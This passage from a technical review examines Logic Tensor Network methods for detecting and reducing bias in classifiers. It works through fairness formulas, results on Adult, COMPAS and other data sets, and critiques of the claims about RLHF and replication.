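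The naive Bayes method is an alternative to the neurosymbolic cycle. An algorithm searches the classifier for discrimination patterns, adds the worst one as a constraint, relearns the classifier and repeats until no pattern is left. On COMPAS, Choi and colleagues found 2,695 patterns at $\delta=0.1$ and eliminated all of them with three constraints. Their algorithm automatically turns each finding into a correction, a step that the neurosymbolic cycle leaves to a person. But it works only with naive Bayes classifiers, whereas an LTN can work with any network that gradient descent can train. The algorithm's guarantee of group fairness also holds only if the independence assumption does.

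### Finding bias that nobody expected

Neither fairness experiment tested whether the cycle can discover an unknown bias. Wagner had added the bias to the simulated data, and the bias in the public data sets was already so well known that, according to the thesis, detecting it required no explanation method. The thesis describes no participants in either experiment, so there is also no evidence on whether a loan officer or auditor could read a SHAP chart, write a suitable rule and judge when to stop.

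Wagner came closer to testing diagnosis in an experiment with photographs. Following a well-known experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, Wagner trained a classifier on 80 images of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. Queries on 1,000 further images confirmed that the classifier associated wolves with snow. Here too, Wagner had planted the flaw and knew which question to ask. Wagner acknowledges that a query can confirm a general pattern only after somebody has specified it. In the thesis, Wagner suggests using other explanation methods to find candidate patterns.

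### Querying concepts inside an image classifier

The fairness rules refer only to a network's outputs and to groups of people. To ask about snow or stripes, a user needs a predicate for something the network was not trained to report. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) proposed letting users make such queries and then confirm or reject a revision of the network. Their 2024 paper presents the idea as a way to align AI systems with human values.

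The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. A simple classifier called a linear probe then learns to tell the two sets apart by the activity they produce in one of the network's inner layers. The probe's output becomes the truth value of the predicate "has stripes", which the user can combine with other predicates in a formula. In the thesis, Wagner discards any concept the probe classifies with less than 85% accuracy, on the grounds that the network has not learned a distinct version of it.

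Wagner and d'Avila Garcez applied this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 150 example images for each concept. The rule "anything horse-like with stripes is a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images. At the thesis's setting of $p=2$, a single complete exception would lower a perfect score to 0.982, so exceptions were very rare. But any image without a striped, horse-like animal also satisfies the rule, so the score's value as evidence about zebras depends on how many of the images contained such an animal.

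The network also classified a picture of a quagga as a zebra, the example that d'Avila Garcez later used to illustrate the neurosymbolic cycle. Quaggas had brown stripes, so the authors added this rule:

$$\forall x:\ \text{horse-like}(x)\wedge\text{striped}(x)\wedge\neg\,\text{black-and-white}(x)\rightarrow\neg\,\text{zebra}(x)$$

After five iterations of retraining, the rule's satisfaction level had risen from 0.09 to 0.94. The truth value of "zebra" for the quagga picture was now 0.08, while "horse-like and striped" remained at 0.97.

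The result shows that a rule about inner concepts can change a decision quickly, but perhaps for very few images. Ordinary zebras are black and white, so they satisfy the new rule and would have raised the initial score. At $p=2$, that score could be as low as 0.09 only if nearly every image violated the rule almost completely. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez must therefore have calculated the score on images much like the quagga, unless the black-and-white probe failed on ordinary zebras. The final values for the quagga picture alone imply a score of about 0.92, close to the reported 0.94. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report how well the retrained network recognised ordinary zebras or other animals. It might now fail to recognise a zebra in a sepia photograph or one covered in red dust.

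The quagga is also an awkward example because biologists classify it as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's first answer was defensible. Retraining moved the network away from the accepted definition and toward the user's. Retraining with a badly chosen fairness rule would introduce errors in the same way.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy a rule with concepts that mean something other than what the user intended, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a driving system must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. If it confuses the two, it still satisfies the rule because it stops every time it should. The confusion matters once another rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

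Wagner and d'Avila Garcez answer that a person can reason about the rules at the symbolic level and compare the conclusions with the network's satisfaction levels. They expect this to "mitigate the risks", but report no experiment on it. Satisfaction levels alone give weak protection, because a shortcut satisfies the user's rules. Further rules can expose the shortcut only if they distinguish the intended meaning from what the network learned instead. The user would also need to test the concepts directly, for example by showing the stripes probe plain horses on grassland and striped shirts. A probe that had learned to recognise grassland could pass the 85% threshold if most of its striped examples were zebras photographed there.

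An experiment in the thesis shows how unstable a concept's meaning can be. Wagner queried CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, about a picture of a factory with a concrete floor. The user named only the concept, and a public database of word meanings supplied alternatives, including linoleum. CLIP gave linoleum a value of 0.68 and concrete 0.32. The values had to add up to 1 across all the descriptions, so the truth value of "concrete floor" depended partly on which other floors the database suggested.

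### Human feedback and language models

In their 2024 paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of aligning language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The manuscript on the journal's website calls this "unethical and ineffective". Wagner and d'Avila Garcez object to the exploitation of data workers in poor countries and to the harm done to workers who spend hours a day on hate speech and descriptions of child abuse. They want alignment to be part of training from the start, with people checking and correcting the network's knowledge in stages.

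The ethical complaint concerns a real harm, but their proposed method doesn't necessarily avoid it. A probe for abusive images needs examples that somebody has to collect and check, although doing this for 150 examples would expose far fewer people than rating answers at scale. Developers have also found ways to reduce exposure within feedback training. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model, instead of human raters, judges the harmfulness of answers against written principles.

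Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's description of RLHF as "ineffective" is too strong. They support it by citing one other work and report no test of their own. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, whose work they cite as an example of RLHF, found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Human preference is an imperfect standard, since people can prefer a flattering or confidently wrong answer. RLHF doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but neither does an LTN, because its rules are soft constraints.

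The paper does not compare the neurosymbolic cycle with RLHF. Its evidence comes from small classifiers of tabular data and one image classifier, while RLHF is used mainly for language models. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave adapting the cycle to language models for future research, and call the question of how to repair such models, or build more modular ones, "a complex one".

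## How other researchers have extended and challenged the approach

Wagner did not measure how much the fairness rules reduced accuracy. Greco and colleagues, at the University of Milan-Bicocca and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, measured this in 2023 using their own fairness rule. Other teams have since moved from group to individual fairness, compared logic with an ordinary penalty, and replaced the fairness rule with a model of how the data became biased.

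### One weighted rule for two groups

Wagner's method takes five rules and a division of each gender into fifths. Greco's team uses a single formula, in which $C(x)$ means that person $x$ receives the positive decision:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Priv}(x)\rightarrow C(x))\ \leftrightarrow\ \forall x\,(\mathrm{Unpriv}(x)\rightarrow C(x))$$

Priv and Unpriv mark members of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The developer gives the formula a weight and can raise that weight to demand more fairness.

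This formula expresses demographic parity only because an LTN replaces "for all" with an average. In ordinary logic, it has little to do with approval rates. It holds if a bank approves every man and every woman, but also if the bank rejects one man and all the women, because both sides are then false.

Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, and $p$ is 1. An implication with a false condition counts as fully true, so the men's side of the formula is true for the 60 approved men and all 100 women, which averages to 160/200, or 0.80. The women's side averages to 142/200, or 0.71. The double arrow measures how closely these two values agree, and the choice of implication determines how training reduces the difference between them.

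Greco and colleagues recommend the Gödel implication, which equals 1 if $a \le b$ and $b$ otherwise. If the double arrow consists of two such implications joined by "and", it scores 0.71, and only more approvals for women can raise it. With the default implication the score is 0.66, and a small increase in either number raises it, by 0.53 times the increase for women and 0.30 times the increase for men. The default therefore also pushes the network to approve more men, whatever their labels. This may be why only Gödel's implication avoided a noticeable drop in accuracy at the fairest setting, although the team found that every implication it tried could improve fairness.

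The team says training can make "if privileged, then approved" truer by raising approval or by lowering group membership. Membership can't change, so they want an operator that only raises approval. But membership is always 0 or 1, and for those values the default operator gives $C(x)$ the same score and gradient as Gödel's. The two operators can differ only in the double arrow, where both sides are fractions.

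The exponent $p$ also matters, because parity is about averages and the formula tracks averages only when $p=1$. Greco's team got its best results with $p=1$, whereas Wagner used $p=5$.

The formula also depends on group sizes. With 200 men and 100 women at the same approval rates, the men's side scores 0.73 and the women's 0.81, so training would approve more men. Yet the rule helped women on the Adult dataset, which has about two men for every woman. The program presumably balances the groups or limits each side to its own group, though the printed formula does neither.

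| Data set | Accuracy, label rules only | Accuracy with fairness rule | Disparate impact ratio with rule | Gap between groups with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.949 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.957 | 0.020 |
| German credit | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.966 | 0.021 |

Accuracy rose on all three data sets. Greco and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its training data and that the fairness rule limited this. But the network's accuracy was low to begin with. For comparison, FNNC reached about 85% on Adult under a fairness constraint, and approving everybody in the German data would be right 70% of the time, with perfect parity. With a better network, fairness would also reduce accuracy again. Judging by the label rates in Adult, a perfect predictor would have to misclassify at least 6% of people to equalise the two groups.

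It is unclear how fair the unconstrained network is. The ratios and gaps that Greco's team lists for it match those of the raw labels to three decimals on every data set. That is implausible for a network that misclassifies 20% to 37% of people, so the figures probably describe the labels themselves. This could also explain why Wagner found a ratio of at most 0.4 on COMPAS, where Greco's team lists 0.805, since a classifier can exaggerate a gap in its labels. For example, if people in one group have a 45% chance of reoffending and people in another have a 55% chance, a network that knows only each person's group will predict that everybody in the second group reoffends and nobody in the first does.

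These results independently support the 2021 claim by suggesting that an LTN can come close to parity without losing accuracy relative to its own baseline. They also weaken the idea that a readable formula is enough, because the same formula gave different trade-offs under different operators, and Wagner used settings that worked less well in Greco's tests, although the rules took a different form.

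### Counterfactual fairness

Equal rates for two groups don't guarantee that each person would have received the same decision as a member of the other group. Matt Kusner and colleagues made this the definition of counterfactual fairness in 2017:

$$P(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s'}=y \mid S=s, X=x)=P(\hat Y=y \mid S=s, X=x)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $S$ the protected attribute and $X$ the person's other features. The subscript $S\leftarrow s'$ means that the attribute takes the other value and everything it influences changes with it. Heilmann and colleagues built this definition into an LTN.

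Working out the changes requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on other features and on unobserved background factors. Suppose a test score equals 60, plus 5 for men, plus a background factor. A woman who scored 68 has a background factor of 8, so under the model she would have scored 73 if she were a man. Comparing her with a man who scored 68 would ignore the effect of gender on the score.

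Nobody knows the true equations for real data. The developer instead draws a causal graph, which shows only what influences what. In Heilmann's law-school example, gender and race affect test scores and grades, and these determine admission. A causal normalizing flow, a type of neural network that learns reversible equations, then fits the data to the graph and estimates each person's counterfactual version. The fairness rule compares the two versions:

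$$\forall x \in T,\ \forall x' \in \mathrm{cf}(x,S):\ D(x)\leftrightarrow D(x')$$

$T$ is the data set, and $\mathrm{cf}(x,S)$ is the set of estimated counterfactuals for person $x$. The developer can also write a separate rule for each subgroup, such as Black women.

Heilmann's team compared the LTN with three methods that generate their own counterfactuals. One uses the same causal flow but trains an ordinary network on the real people and their counterfactuals together. Another, by Vincent Grari and colleagues, trains competing networks and penalises differences between a person and their counterfactual. The third, DCEVAE, by Hyemi Kim and colleagues, separates features that depend on the protected attribute from the rest. Unfairness in the table is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterfactual. The protected attribute is gender in Adult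 and the law-school data, and race in COMPAS.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: unfairness | Law school: error | Law school: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTN, label rules only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 67.1% | 0.156 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| LTN, one fairness rule | 75.8% | 0.065 | 67.5% | 0.047 | 0.782 | 0.003 |
| LTN, subgroup rules | 81.2% | 0.055 | 65.1% | 0.045 | 0.796 | 0.001 |
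| Causal flow | 82.5% | 0.074 | 66.1% | 0.072 | 0.771 | 0.012 |
| Competing networks | 77.7% | 0.216 | 68.5% | 0.107 | 0.906 | 0.227 |
| DCEVAE | 83.1% | 0.109 | 66.5% | 0.188 | 0.754 | 0.210 |

The LTN with subgroup rules was the least unfair on every data set, though never the most accurate. With a single fairness rule instead, the LTN was no more accurate on Adult than predicting a low income for everybody, which would be right about 76% of the time and perfectly counterfactually fair. The subgroup rules did much better on Adult. The single rule had also helped white men most and made predictions less fair for women in the "other" racial category, and the subgroup rules corrected most of this unevenness.

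The test favours the LTN over two of the methods it was compared with, because the causal flow supplied the counterfactuals for both the LTN's training and the test. When the team switched to counterfactuals from Grari's method, the LTN still did clearly better on COMPAS, scoring 0.115 against 0.177. On Adult the difference, 0.200 against 0.208, was within the variation between runs, and on the law-school data the fairness rule had no effect. DCEVAE's results differed so much from those its developers reported that the comparison with it is not very informative. The causal flow is the closest match to the LTN, since it used the same counterfactuals and the same size of network. The LTN with subgroup rules reduced unfairness by about a quarter on Adult and more than a third on COMPAS compared with the causal flow, but was roughly one percentage point less accurate.

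Heilmann and colleagues also automated turning a diagnosis into a rule, which a person does in the 2021 cycle. For each person with a negative prediction, their program changes one feature at a time and records which changes reverse the decision. It then looks for features that people can't reasonably change, such as age or marital status, and for which a change reverses decisions more often in one group than in another. For each such feature, it adds a rule that changing the feature must not alter the decision for the affected group.

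On COMPAS, the program found such an imbalance in age for Black defendants. One added rule lowered unfairness from 0.047 to 0.032, but it also lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 64.5%, and the imbalance grew for other features, especially the number of prior offences. The team reported one run on Adult in which the program added three rules in turn. Average unfairness fell from 0.063 to 0.050, while unfairness in the worst-affected subgroup nearly doubled, from 0.073 to 0.139. Repeating the cycle can therefore harm some people even as the overall score improves. The team left the use of more than one such rule to further research.

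### Changing the definition of fairness

Kestel and Kern, at LMU Munich, see the main attraction of neurosymbolic methods in their flexibility. Most methods against bias serve one definition of fairness, so a public agency that changes its definition may have to replace its method too. With an LTN, it would change a formula. In Kestel and Kern's notation, $\mathbf P(x)$ is the prediction, $y(x)$ the true outcome, $a(x)$ the protected attribute and $\perp$ means "is independent of":

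| Definition | Formula for every person $x$ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\mathbf P(x)\perp a(x)$ |
| Equal error rates | $y(x)=y \Rightarrow \mathbf P(x)\perp a(x)$ |
| Equal meaning of a prediction | $\mathbf P(x)=y \Rightarrow y(x)\perp a(x)$ |
| Counterfactual fairness | $\mathbf P(x)=\mathbf P(\mathrm{cf}(x))$ |

An agency could compare the same predictor under several of these formulas before using it. But swapping formulas is more complicated than the table suggests. Independence is a property of a population, not of one person, so someone still has to program a differentiable measure of it, which is much the same work as writing a penalty without logic.

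Readable formulas can also be wrong. Kestel and Kern include the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions, which limits the distance between two predictions to a multiple of the distance between the people. Their formula reverses the two distances, so it requires people with similar predictions to be similar. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would violate it.

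Kestel and Kern tested what the logic itself contributes. They trained a network on American survey data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, then continued training it in two ways. One version used an LTN-style formula for counterfactual fairness, and the other added an ordinary penalty for the same purpose, based on cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. The counterfactual changed only the person's recorded race.

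The results were almost identical. The gap in positive predictions between the racial groups fell from 0.130 to 0.088 with the formula and to 0.091 with the penalty, while accuracy stayed between 79.1% and 79.4%. About two thirds of the gap remained in both cases, which is unsurprising because other features can still carry information about race. The penalty, however, mainly moved the disadvantaged group's predictions towards the other group's, while the formula moved both.

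This small test covers one data set and does not report how much results varied between runs, but it bears directly on the 2021 claim. It held the network constant, unlike Wagner's comparisons, and logic made no notable difference to fairness or accuracy. Kestel and Kern instead defend logic because it lets people state and combine constraints without working on the statistics.

Other researchers also describe alternatives to Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) that have strengths an LTN lacks. Besides Logical Neural Networks, which offer guarantees, these include NeuRules, by Sascha Xu and colleagues. NeuRules learns a list of readable rules and uses them to make decisions, so a person can delete a biased rule from the finished model. It has achieved competitive accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, though its developers did not design it to reduce bias. Methods that correct a model's outputs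 work even when an agency can reach the model only through a supplier's interface, whereas an LTN needs access to the weights.

### Modelling how the data became biased

These rules all require some kind of equal treatment. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2026) instead models the source of the bias. The user describes how bias might have turned fair data into the recorded data, using ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical rules. A neural network then learns to predict the unobserved fair outcome.

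Their template for biased labels has two rules. A loan officer approves an applicant who would repay unless negative bias intervenes, and approves one who would not repay if positive bias intervenes. If the network gives an applicant the probability $h$ of repaying, the probability of a recorded approval is

$$P(\text{approved}) = h\,(1-p_{\text{neg}})+(1-h)\,p_{\text{pos}}.$$

Suppose an audit of the bank that approved 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women finds that its officers rejected 30% of the women who would have repaid but made no other mistakes. For women, $p_{\text{neg}}$ is then 0.3 and $p_{\text{pos}}$ is 0. Training fits $0.7h$ to the recorded approvals, so the average $h$ for women rises to 0.42/0.7, or 0.60. A rejection no longer counts as proof that a woman would default. If the network's estimate for her was 0.60, there is still a 31% chance that she would have repaid. For new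 applicants, the bank removes the bias rules and uses $h$ directly.

If the audit had found no bias, $p_{\text{neg}}$ would be 0 and the average for women would stay at 0.42. By contrast, with people matched by rank, Wagner's equal-treatment rules push towards parity whether or not the audit finds bias.

The bias probabilities are hard to find. An approval rate of 42% fits a true repayment rate of 42% with no bias just as well as a true rate of 60% with 30% of deserving applicants wrongly rejected, so the network cannot learn both the bias and the true rate from the recorded labels. The user needs outside knowledge or a sample with both biased and correct labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 people from the disadvantaged group who deserve a positive decision are enough to estimate the bias to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. They found that small errors in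 the bias probabilities did little harm in simulated data. In the bank example, though, an error of up to ten points either way could put the estimate of the women's true repayment rate anywhere from 52.5% to 70%.

In simulations with 10,000 people, the method came close to a network trained on unbiased data. When the groups truly differed, it preserved the difference, while rival methods removed it and lost accuracy. The team also used an earlier study's records of 856 students, which included their real exam results and predictions by people primed to be biased against male students. Trained on the biased predictions, the method predicted the real results better than its rivals did, but not as well as a network trained on the real results. The team set the bias probabilities using the real results, which a developer could do only for a sample.

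When the team scored the methods against the biased labels instead, the competing methods appeared better. This matters for the 2021 claim about accuracy because Wagner's three data sets have only one set of labels, so a network that corrects discrimination in those labels scores lower on accuracy.

Adriaensen and colleagues did not compare their method with an LTN. Kestel and Kern credit the method with provable guarantees, but any guarantee holds only if the user has described the bias correctly.

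### Replication and scale

No published study appears to have rerun the 2021 experiments. Greco and colleagues note that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used a version of LTN that is "no longer available", and used published results for the competing methods in their own comparisons. Heilmann and colleagues adapted the label rules and restated the finding that fairness came without a loss of accuracy, without testing it. Kestel and Kern searched the literature from 2019 to early 2026 and found only seven works proposing neurosymbolic methods against bias, none of which is a replication.

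The tests have also stayed small, and nearly all use tables of personal records. The main exception is Adriaensen's experiment with photographs of celebrities, which tests the method on images but barely tests fairness. A standard image network learned to tell whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Human annotators had labelled this inconsistently, and their errors varied with whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurred picture. Modelling all three influences together worked better than modelling any one of them, and recovered part of the improvement that came from training on corrected labels.

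None of the four teams has reported a fairness test on a language model, and Greco and colleagues explicitly exclude such models. Counterfactual rules are harder to apply to text than to tables because names, pronouns and descriptions of past work in a job application can all reveal gender. In *Counterfactual Latent Representations*, Kestel and Kern (2026) propose using an existing language encoder to turn the text into numbers and a decoder to link some of those numbers to features in a causal graph. Another network then learns to change the numbers to match how the features would change according to the graph. They presented the design at a conference in September 2026, but the abstract gives no results. The work is part of LMU Munich's project *Ethical AI through Neurosymbolic Methods*, which lists safety in large language models among its planned applications.
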